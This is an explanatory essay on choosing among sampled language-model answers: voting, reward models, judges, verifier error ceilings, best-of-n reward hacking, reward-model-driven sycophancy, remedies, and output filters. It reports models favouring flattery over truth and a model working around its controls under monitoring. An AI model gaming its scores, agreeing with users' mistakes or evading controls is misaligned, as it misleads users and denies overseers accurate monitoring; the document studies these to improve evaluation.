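Even when one wrong answer is more common than the right answer, voting among ten candidates is better than taking one, because voting removes the scattered mistakes and the right answer sometimes beats the common error by luck. With a hundred candidates, the right answer seldom wins. A developer who tested this question with ten candidates would conclude that voting works, and would then make the system worse by adding more.

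*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, with enough candidates, the accuracy of a vote equals the share of questions whose most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick tested this on 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. The vote levelled off at 45% by about 64 candidates, while coverage reached 88%. The right answer can win without a majority. The model solved only 20% of the problems more than half the time, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where most candidates were wrong but disagreed with one another.

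### Reward models and judges

A reward model can rank open-ended text, which a vote can't. To build one, developers typically replace the last layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number, then fit that number to people's preferences. Liu and colleagues give the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

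If A's reward is 1 higher than the other answer's, the formula gives a 73% chance that A is preferred, and if it is 2 higher, 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to every answer's reward leaves the fit unchanged. The rewards can therefore rank the candidate answers to a question, but a raw reward doesn't show whether even the best one is correct.

A reward model ranks answers most reliably when they resemble its training data. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) note that reward models give higher scores to certain formatting and surface patterns, which do not necessarily accompany correct reasoning. Choosing from more candidates can even lower accuracy. In their GSM8K experiment, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by 512 candidates.

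A language model can also act as judge without special training. The software gives it the question and a candidate answer, and asks for a grade or a yes-or-no verdict. Changing the prompt is enough to change what the judge looks for. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) lists known biases of such judges, including a preference for answers in a certain position and for the judge's own output.

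Judges also accept many wrong answers. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to 500 MATH problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. The judges tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight.

### Proof checkers and unit tests

Mechanical checks run a fixed procedure. A proof checker such as Lean goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows. Wrong proofs do not pass, so the software can keep drawing answers until a proof passes. If the checker also accepts the correct proofs, the accuracy of the chosen answers equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one drawn answer is correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, add that rejecting some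 valid proofs does little harm, because the software can draw more. The method works only for problems that someone has stated in the checker's formal language, and an accepted proof establishes only that formal statement. If the statement mistranslates the user's question, the proof can be valid without answering what the user asked.

Unit tests are available far more often. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave different verdicts on the same code from one run to the next. They also ran the tests in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and some of those solutions failed for 35 of 122 problems.

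A check can also work perfectly but measure the wrong thing. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) applied several selectors to the same 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and a majority vote was right 45.5% of the time. A perfect verifier reached 77.2%, which was the coverage, or the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 32. A verifier that checked only whether the answer had the required format reached 21.3%.

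### The ceiling set by a verifier's errors

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right in 20% of draws. Out of 100 candidates, 20 are right and 18 of those pass, while 80 are wrong and 8 of those pass. So 18 of the 26 accepted answers, or 69%, are right. If the software redraws until an answer passes, that answer has the same 69% chance of being right, however many draws the software allows.

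Iyengar gives the exact formula for a limited number of draws. Let p be the probability that a candidate is right, τ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. Then a = τp is the chance that a candidate is right and accepted, and s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. If the software draws n candidates and returns a random accepted one, the chance of returning a right answer is

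(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate passes. It approaches 1 as n grows, which leaves a/s as the ceiling. In the example:

| Candidates | Coverage | Returns a right answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 31% | under 0.1% |

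Returning the first candidate that passes gives the same accuracy without generating the rest. In Iyengar's tests on programming problems, stopping early succeeded as often as running the full plan and used 5 to 25% less of the budget.

With a single candidate, the verifier in the table makes results worse, because it sometimes rejects a right answer when there is no other to use instead. Iyengar found the same with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, another set of GitHub issues. Filtering single attempts through a language model lowered the share of fixed issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

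Reducing false acceptances raises the ceiling most. Cutting f from 10% to 1% raises it from 69% to 96%, whereas accepting every right answer would raise it only to 71%. The ceiling also depends on the question. If the model is right in only 1% of draws, the answers accepted by the same verifier, with f at 10%, are right 8% of the time. A verifier's accuracy on ordinary questions can therefore greatly overstate its accuracy on hard ones, which also take the most draws.

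This is why extra attempts can do more harm than good even if computation is free. Stroebl and colleagues generated 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and used its original tests as the verifier. They then used HumanEval+, a longer set of hidden tests, to check which accepted programs were correct. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1, a wrong one as a loss of between 0 and 8, and no program as 0. When the loss was above 0, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When it was above 1, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

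They also found that programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. This seems to conflict with Iyengar's finding that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The findings can both be true because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and often pass, but there are few of them. For example, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the verifier accepted every right program, Iyengar's rates would make 88% of the weak model's accepted programs right and 97% of the strong one's. Developers who upgrade the model have to measure the verifier's error rate again, because it changes even if the tests stay the same.

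Iyengar proves that taking the majority of k verdicts from a judge, instead of a single verdict, lowers the ceiling on accuracy exactly when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right ones. On the MATH problems, nine verdicts raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by 3%, and the accuracy of the returned answers barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right answers by 7%. Accuracy there improved by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. The extra verdicts helped more on GPQA, where the judges' mistakes were less widely shared.

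### Selectors compared on the same candidates

The most informative experiments keep the candidates fixed and change only the selector. Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Selector | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 66.9% |
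| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 72.7% |
| Weaver, a weighted combination of verifiers | 87.7% |
| Perfect selector (coverage) | 91.9% |

The familiar selectors recovered less than a fifth of the possible gain, and self-verification did slightly worse than taking the first answer. Weaver, the team's own method, recovered over four fifths. It combines up to 33 verifiers, which are reward models and judges, and turns each one's score into a yes or no. It then estimates each verifier's reliability from how the verifiers agree and disagree, using correct labels for 1% of the questions, and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Single verifiers differ in accuracy by up to 37.5 points, which helps explain why weighting them is useful.

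Checking answers this way takes a lot of computation. On the GPQA questions, the full set of verifiers needed about 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10^18 arithmetic operations) per question. A small network trained to imitate their combined score reduced this to about 1 exaFLOP and kept 98% of the accuracy.

Weaver's result may not carry over to other questions and models. The usual form of the reliability estimate assumes that verifiers' errors are independent, given whether an answer is right or wrong, but the eight judges that accepted so many of the same wrong answers came from Weaver's own published data. Iyengar applied the Weaver score to that data and found that it chose right answers to 86–93% of the MATH problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it chose right answers to about 43%, fewer than the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1%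 on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset, but with candidate answers from a newer Llama model.

A trained verifier doesn't always beat a simple vote among the candidate answers. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared the two on questions where the 32 candidates included both right and wrong answers. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the verifier reduced wrong selections from 24.7% to 3.1%. On GSM8K it was only about one point better than the vote. The vote chose correctly 99.7% of the time when most GSM8K candidates were right, compared with 92.7% for the verifier. When right candidates were in the minority, the vote succeeded 19.3% of the time, slightly less than choosing at random.

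Most of these experiments use small or older open-weight models, partly because researchers can reuse thousands of published answers. Current frontier models solve far more of these problems at the first attempt, which leaves less room for selection to improve their results. The formulas still apply to questions that the newer models sometimes get wrong.

### Parallel sampling in current products

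The OpenAI products most likely to use parallel sampling with selection are the "pro" versions of its reasoning models, which it has sold since o1. OpenAI has not said how they work. When o1 pro mode came out, *Higher Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the algorithm was undisclosed. OpenAI's page for the later *o3-pro* describes it as a version of o3 "with more compute for better responses", and *Introducing GPT-5* calls GPT-5 pro a version with "extended reasoning". VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 not AGI but capable of generating software on demand* added that GPT-5 pro used "parallel compute at test time", which could mean either choosing among candidate answers or merging them.

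OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says that pro mode applies "more model work" to a request and then returns one final answer. It doesn't state whether that work consists of several candidates, a longer chain of reasoning or both. It tells developers that they needn't ask for several candidate answers in the prompt, which is at most a hint that pro mode generates them itself. The guide gives no figure for the gain in accuracy, and advises developers to compare pro and standard modes on their own tasks. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists pro mode among the features that GPT-6 keeps.

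A pro model's price doesn't show how it produces its answers. TechRepublic reported that o1-pro cost $150 per million input tokens and $600 per million output tokens, ten times the price of o1. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 that scores 54 on ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives a ratio of twelve for GPT-5.2. Ten or twelve parallel attempts would explain such prices, but so would much longer reasoning or a high profit margin. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began charging the standard rate per token in pro mode and billing for all the tokens the extra work uses. OpenRouter describes GPT-6 Astra Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra with pro mode switched on, and warns that a typical request costs several times more and takes much longer.

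OpenAI does describe a different feature, called multi-agent, in some detail. One instance of GPT-5.6 divides a task among several others, which work in parallel, and then combines their results. Like LaMDA's search stage, this does more than choose among finished answers, so coverage doesn't limit its accuracy in the same way. However, the combining instance can introduce mistakes.

Published benchmark scores also need careful reading, because a score from "five attempts" can be either an average over the attempts or the share of tasks solved at least once. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the coding scores are averages over five trials with default sampling unless the card notes otherwise. Averaging makes a score more precise without selecting among the answers. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task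 on each attempt, its average over five trials is about 50%, but it solves about 97% of the tasks at least once.

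## What happens when the score rewards the wrong thing

A reward model gives high scores to answers that resemble the ones people liked, and some bad answers resemble them too. Such an answer may be rare in a single draw, but one will almost certainly turn up among enough candidates, and the software will return it because it has the highest score. As the number of candidates grows, the score of the returned answer keeps rising, while its true quality may rise at first and then fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

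Even a very accurate score can fail in this way. Suppose a score ranks a model's answers perfectly except for 1% of them, which are worthless but get the highest scores. The quality of every other answer equals its place in the ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Candidates | Average place in the score's ranking | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
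| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | under 0.001 |

This score puts 98% of random pairs of answers in the right order. But picking the highest-scoring of 100 candidates gives worse answers than picking one at random, because 63% of such batches contain a worthless answer, and that answer always scores highest.

### How OpenAI measured the curve

Plotting true quality against n would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead of people. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model, as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy then chose among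 the candidate answers, and the gold model scored the choice.

For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, about 6 candidates give a gain of 0.75, about 150 give the maximum of 1, and about 22,000 give 0.75 again. On this curve, the gain reaches three quarters of its maximum at a quarter of the KL divergence needed to reach the peak.

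Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of new runs with n up to 60,000 well. They calculated KL from n with a separate formula, which Beirami and colleagues later proved gives only an upper bound, so their horizontal axis is best read as a transformed count of candidates.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times didn't. A larger answering model did not make the problem worse. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

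Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose a score equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then on average only 1 point better than average. The score overstates the answer's quality, but a higher score still predicts a better answer, so average quality would never fall as n grew. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other distribution, or that something besides noise is causing the fall, such as scores that stop tracking quality among extreme answers.

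The experiment measures how far a small copy of the gold model departs from the original, so it cannot reveal a fault that the two share. The gold model learned from human preferences, so if people like being flattered, the experiment counts a flattering answer as a good one.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models and worked out how much preference data a given amount of selection needs. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, and their largest dataset 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified model where true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that

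gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons contain information about at most 2M answers, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The best of m normal draws lies at most about σ × √(2 log m) above the average, which gives the second limit. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), drawing more candidates cannot raise this ceiling, because the data contain nothing more to select on.

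More data raises the bound on the gain very slowly. If p is 1%, the bound is 4.2σ with 300,000 comparisons and 4.3σ with 600,000. The square-root-logarithmic form explained 97–99% of the variation in the experiments. The bound implies that the gain cannot keep growing, but it does not predict a fall.

### When a larger n must lower quality

Gao and colleagues found their curve by trying out formulas. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason for its shape. As n grows, best-of-n returns answers that the score ranks ever higher, and in the limit only the top-ranked ones. If these are worse than the answers a moderate n returns, quality must fall at some point as n increases further. Their theorem adds that average quality changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall,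 or fall and then rise. They call the result the inevitability of reward hacking, although it allows for scores for which quality never falls.

The theorem as stated is too broad because it covers any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose the good answers are those between the 65th and 75th percentiles of the score, plus the top 1%. The chance of returning a good answer is then 11% with one draw, 17.7% with four, 13.8% with ten and 63% with a hundred, so it rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, average quality does change direction at most once as n grows if quality itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. Otherwise, a developer who finds a peak at a small n may have missed a higher one.

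Khalaf and colleagues used a small open model's answers to 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers per prompt, and proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some versions, a quarter of the labels were noisy, to imitate disagreement between raters. True quality rose and then fell with some proxies, but with others it fell from the start, so the best policy was not to select at all.

### Agreement with a user's mistake

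Raters and reward models can both favour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. They labelled each pair for 23 features and estimated how much each feature influenced the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

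The same team then ran the clearest test of how the selector itself affects the answers. They collected 266 common misconceptions and grouped them by difficulty. The hardest were those that Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, rated most likely to be true. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. A version of Claude 1.3, prompted to be sycophantic, wrote 4,096 answers to each prompt. The selector was the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For comparison, the team applied an ideal selector, which returns a truthful answer whenever there is one.

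On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model returned a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time and the ideal selector about 25%. Since the ideal selector fails only when no candidate is truthful, the two figures separate the causes:

| Hardest misconceptions | Share |
|---|---|
| No truthful answer among the candidates | about 25% |
| A truthful answer available, but a sycophantic one chosen | about 50% |
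| A truthful answer chosen | about 25% |

The selector therefore picked a truthful answer in only about a third of the cases where one existed. Drawing more candidates could have helped only with the first row, while a better selector could have helped with the second.

Part of the result in the second row may reflect the reward model's factual errors more than a preference for flattery. A reward model trained alongside Claude 2 may well make the same errors that define the hardest group. Sharma and colleagues also tested the same reward model with an opening exchange added to the text it scored, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. This version left fewer sycophantic answers across the whole set of misconceptions, so at least some of the sycophancy came from what the reward model favoured rather than from factual errors. The figures are weak evidence of how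 often a product flatters its users, because the candidate answers came from a model instructed to flatter.

Even here, selection with the ordinary Claude 2 reward model made answers more truthful on average, though the ideal selector did much better. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from the same version of Claude 1.3 without telling it to be sycophantic. As the number of answers rose, the model's accuracy depended less on what the user claimed to believe, and it less often repeated a user's mistaken attribution of a poem. Selection with a reward model that sometimes scores flattery above truth can therefore still reduce flattery, if the reward model scores truth higher more often.

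Training against the same reward model had a different effect. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat wrong attributions and to praise work that the user liked. The two experiments started from different models and the training used its own mix of prompts, so they don't isolate the difference between selecting and training. But they show that one reward model can push the same behaviour in opposite directions, depending on how developers use it.

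Shapira and colleagues proposed and tested an explanation for such mixed results. By their covariance rule, selection makes agreement more common on a prompt only if agreeing answers are more likely than others to be selected. For each of several thousand prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for three reward models of quite different designs, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

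They then divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, and ran best-of-n on answers from a different model. Sycophancy rose with n in the first group and fell in the second, so the direction of the score gap on one model's answers predicted how selection would affect another's. Average sycophancy across both groups could easily fall, as it did in the test with 32 answers, even while selection made a large minority of conversations more sycophantic.

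The 30–40% figure is a share of prompts, not answers, and Shapira and colleagues give a reason it may be off. They used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, one telling the model to support the user and the other to put accuracy first. The supportive answers may also have been warmer, more assertive or of a different length, and the team did not control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have been responding partly to style. This matters less for the prediction about n, which held for answers written without those instructions.

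### Length, detail and variety

In the sycophancy experiments, true answers also did far better against sycophantic ones when they included an explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that the Claude 2 reward model scored persuasive sycophantic answers above brief corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. When the corrections explained why the user was wrong, the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time even on the hardest misconceptions, and less often on the rest. The sycophantic answers were unusually polished because each had been selected as the best of 4,096, whereas people had written the brief corrections by hand.

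Yu and colleagues describe a reward model that ranked a long, wrong answer first of 1,000. In the GSM8K problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The top-ranked answer had four numbered steps, but it calculated Raymond's laundry as half of David's instead of half of Sarah's, so it gave the difference between Raymond and David as 50 pounds instead of 100. On another problem, a short, correct answer in the required format ranked 976th. Both examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the failure is.

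Removing the reward for length may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Because these results come from training, they only suggest a risk for best-of-n selection, which can still favour answers that exploit a score's other biases after one is removed.

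Selection also narrows the range of answers that different users receive. If two people ask the same question and each gets a single draw, there is a 1% chance that both answers come from the top tenth of the model's ranking. With best-of-16, the chance is 66%. How similar the two answers are depends on the score. A test suite might accept many different programs, whereas a reward model that gives one particular layout higher scores will result in everyone getting that layout.

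### Selecting less aggressively

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging, and they give a condition for the best n. Write r(u) for the true quality of the answer at quantile u of the score. Best-of-n returns answers with density n × u^(n−1), so average quality peaks where its derivative with respect to n is zero:

∫ r(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

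For the invented score that overrates 1% of answers, the solution is n = 9.5, and nine and ten candidates do equally well. The HedgeTune algorithm solves the equation numerically from a sample of answers with both kinds of score. Somebody has to supply the sample's true scores only once, for instance by paying human raters or running a stronger, more expensive model.

HedgeTune can also tune gentler forms of selection. In soft best-of-n, the software draws n candidates and returns one of them, each with probability proportional to exp(λ × its score). At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. In best-of-Poisson, the software draws a random number of candidates each time, and the resulting distribution of answers is very close to what ideal reward training would produce. To test soft best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed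 the score among the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen λ gave answers about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n.

But a single n or λ is a compromise across prompts. Shapira and colleagues' results imply that n should be larger on prompts where the reward model favours correcting the user and smaller where it favours agreement. They therefore propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that endorse a false belief. For idealised training, they derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from increasing. They did not test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and selection can also favour answers that the detector misjudges.

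*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends hedging to several scores at once. The software combines the answering model's own likelihood with the scores of other models, and sets the weights from a small sample of answers of known quality. A weight can be negative, so a score that usually favours worse answers still provides information. Combining scores helps less when they make the same mistakes. By the paper's formula, if one score picks the right one of two answers 84% of the time, nine scores with independent errors do so 99.9% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine scores reach only 91%, and no number of them can exceed 92%.

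### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Other remedies let the software draw many candidates but make it discount the unusual ones. The best-known is inference-time pessimism, proposed by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They start from a score whose average squared error on ordinary answers is ε². That average can hide a large error on a rare answer, because an answer with probability 3/n adds only 3/n times its squared error to the average. The score can therefore misjudge such an answer by as much as ε × √(n/3), yet the answer appears in over 95% of batches of n candidates. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the loss in true quality grows in proportion to √n × ε, so drawing four times as many candidates doubles the loss.

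KL divergence barely reflects the danger of selecting from many candidates with a flawed score. Some methods instead limit the χ² divergence, which is the average of (q/p − 1)² over the model's own answers, where q/p is the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability. For best-of-n, it is n²/(2n − 1) − 1 if each individual answer is improbable. Going from 16 to 1,000 candidates raises the KL divergence from 1.8 to 5.9 nats, but the χ² divergence from 7 to 499. With a penalty on χ², the ideal rule, as given in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), weights answers in proportion to their scores and treats negative scores as zero. With the KL penalty used in training, the weights grow exponentially with the score.

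As Huang and colleagues intended, the pessimistic rule does not get worse as the number of candidates grows. But it often fails to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-tuned n. Sriraman and Block write that in the original experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly either gave better answers or needed fewer samples. Yu and colleagues call the rule overly conservative because it treats unusually good answers the same as other unusual ones.

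Yu and colleagues propose an alternative called caution, which estimates how far to trust each answer's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. Its predictions are poor on unfamiliar answers. The software subtracts the squared prediction error, times a constant, from each answer's reward. They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to three benchmarks, but trained the small network only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

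| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On the two harder benchmarks, the software did best when it returned the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model. At large n, using the reward model reduced accuracy from 17.3% to 1.7%.

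The low MATH-500 scores need careful interpretation. Bay and Yearick found that a smaller model of the same family solved about 27% of 500 MATH problems in a single attempt, about twice the best result in this table. One possible reason is that the scoring rejected correct answers that did not end with a number in the format the prompt specified. Yu and colleagues note that their penalty favours answers in the expected format. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

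### Whether best-of-n is optimal

Sriraman and Block defend best-of-n in reply to Huang and colleagues, who had judged it suboptimal. The two papers, which share Adam Block as an author, do not contradict each other, because Huang and colleagues measure success by average true reward, while Sriraman and Block use win rate.

The choice between average reward and win rate matters because the unfavourable case for best-of-n depends on a rare answer that the score misjudges by a large amount. Such an answer can outweigh many small improvements in an average of rewards, but it counts as only one lost comparison in a win rate. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely, so it makes misjudged comparisons at most about n times as frequent. If the score misorders a share ε of ordinary pairs, its errors therefore lower the win rate by at most roughly n × ε. A larger n helps only if it finds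 enough better answers to offset the added errors. With the right n, no other way of choosing among sampled answers can do better in general by more than a logarithmic factor.

Even the earlier analysis found tuned best-of-n optimal when an answer is either right or wrong, since average reward and win rate are then practically the same. The disagreement is about open-ended answers, and whether win rate is a good goal for them depends on how serious a mistake would be. Win rate seems reasonable for choosing between two drafts of a birthday speech, but it can mislead for advice about medicines, because a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one may each count as a single loss.

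Sriraman and Block accept that quality still falls when n is too large, and propose a simple change. The software draws N candidates, ranks them by score and returns a random one from the top 1/M of them. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks at random from the best 100. Because M is set separately from N, drawing more candidates makes the ranking more precise without making the selection more extreme. In the invented example where 1% of answers are worthless, this rule gives an average quality of about 0.85, better than best-of-n achieves at any n. But with M = 100 it would return almost only worthless answers, so whoever sets M needs to know roughly where the score stops being reliable.

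Hsu and colleagues try to make that choice automatically for each prompt. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on how scores are distributed near the top. If high scores are very rare, strong selection is the only way to reach them, and a cautious rule wastes computation. If many answers score near the maximum, strong selection gains little and is more likely to pick an answer whose score is too high. Their method estimates this distribution from the candidates' scores and uses it to adjust between the exponential and the proportional weighting. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. But the distribution of scores doesn't show whether the scores are accurate. Two reward models could give the same set of scores to the same candidates, one ranking them correctly and the other putting the worst first, and the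 method would choose the same degree of caution for both.

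## Output filters: blocking, replacing and redrawing answers

Best-of-n returns an answer even if every candidate is bad, because one of them always ranks highest. An output filter checks each answer against a fixed standard, so it can reject them all. A rule, such as a list of forbidden words, either accepts or rejects an answer. A trained classifier gives a score, such as an estimated probability that the answer is harmful, and the software rejects the answer when the score crosses a threshold, as in LaMDA.

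### Thresholds and false alarms

A stricter threshold catches more harmful answers but also flags more harmless ones. The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how rare harmful answers are. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful, and its filter, at the middle setting, catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| Setting | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
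|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 99 | 1 | about 3,000 | 3% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | about 500 | 16% |
| Lenient | 70 | 30 | about 50 | 58% |

At the middle setting, the filter classifies 99.5% of all answers correctly, but 84% of its alarms are false. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly, so overall accuracy is no use for comparing filters.

The share of alarms that are right can be calculated in the same way as the accuracy of the answers that an imperfect verifier accepts. An alarm multiplies the odds that an answer is harmful by the share of harmful answers caught divided by the share of harmless answers flagged. At the middle setting, this is 95% divided by 0.5%, or 190. The odds start at 1 to 999, so an alarm raises them to 190 to 999, a probability of 16%. Catching every harmful answer would raise this only to 17%, while flagging 0.1% of harmless answers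 instead of 0.5% would raise it to 49%. The software could also run a second filter with the same error rates on every flagged answer and act only if both flag it. If the two filters' mistakes were independent, 97% of the remaining alarms would be right, and the share of harmful answers missed would rise from 5% to 10%. But classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, as the eight judges in Iyengar's analysis did, so the real gain would be smaller.

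Some of the behaviour companies look for is much rarer than one answer in a thousand. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around the controls on it in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At that frequency, fewer than 2% of the alarms from a filter with the middle setting's error rates would be correct.

When users are trying to get harmful answers, the filter's main problem is the answers it misses. Suppose they ask only for harmful things and the model complies half the time. Over 99% of the same filter's alarms would then be right, but nearly 5% of the answers it passed would be harmful, compared with about one in 20,000 in the ordinary traffic above. The safety of the answers a filter passes therefore depends on what people ask as well as on the filter's error rates.

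### Checking an answer while the model writes it

A filter that waits for the complete answer has the most evidence, but the user sees nothing until the check is finished. If a product displays words as the model produces them, its filter has to score the partial answer repeatedly as it grows. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, described in early 2025, included one that updated its score after every token. The software can then stop the model as soon as the score crosses the threshold, which also saves the computation needed to generate the rest.

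Partial answers are harder to judge than complete ones. A sentence that begins "If you mix bleach and ammonia" could turn into a warning or a recipe. Repeated checks also give a harmless answer more chances to cross the threshold for blocking. If each of 20 checks had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the filter would stop about 1% of harmless answers. In practice, successive checks cover mostly the same text, so their scores are closely related and the total would be lower. Developers still can't assume that an error rate measured on complete answers holds for a filter that checks answers as they are generated.

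Some software holds back the most recent words until the filter has checked them. The alternative is to show words as they are generated and withdraw the answer if the filter flags it, but the user may already have read it by then.

### What happens after a rejection
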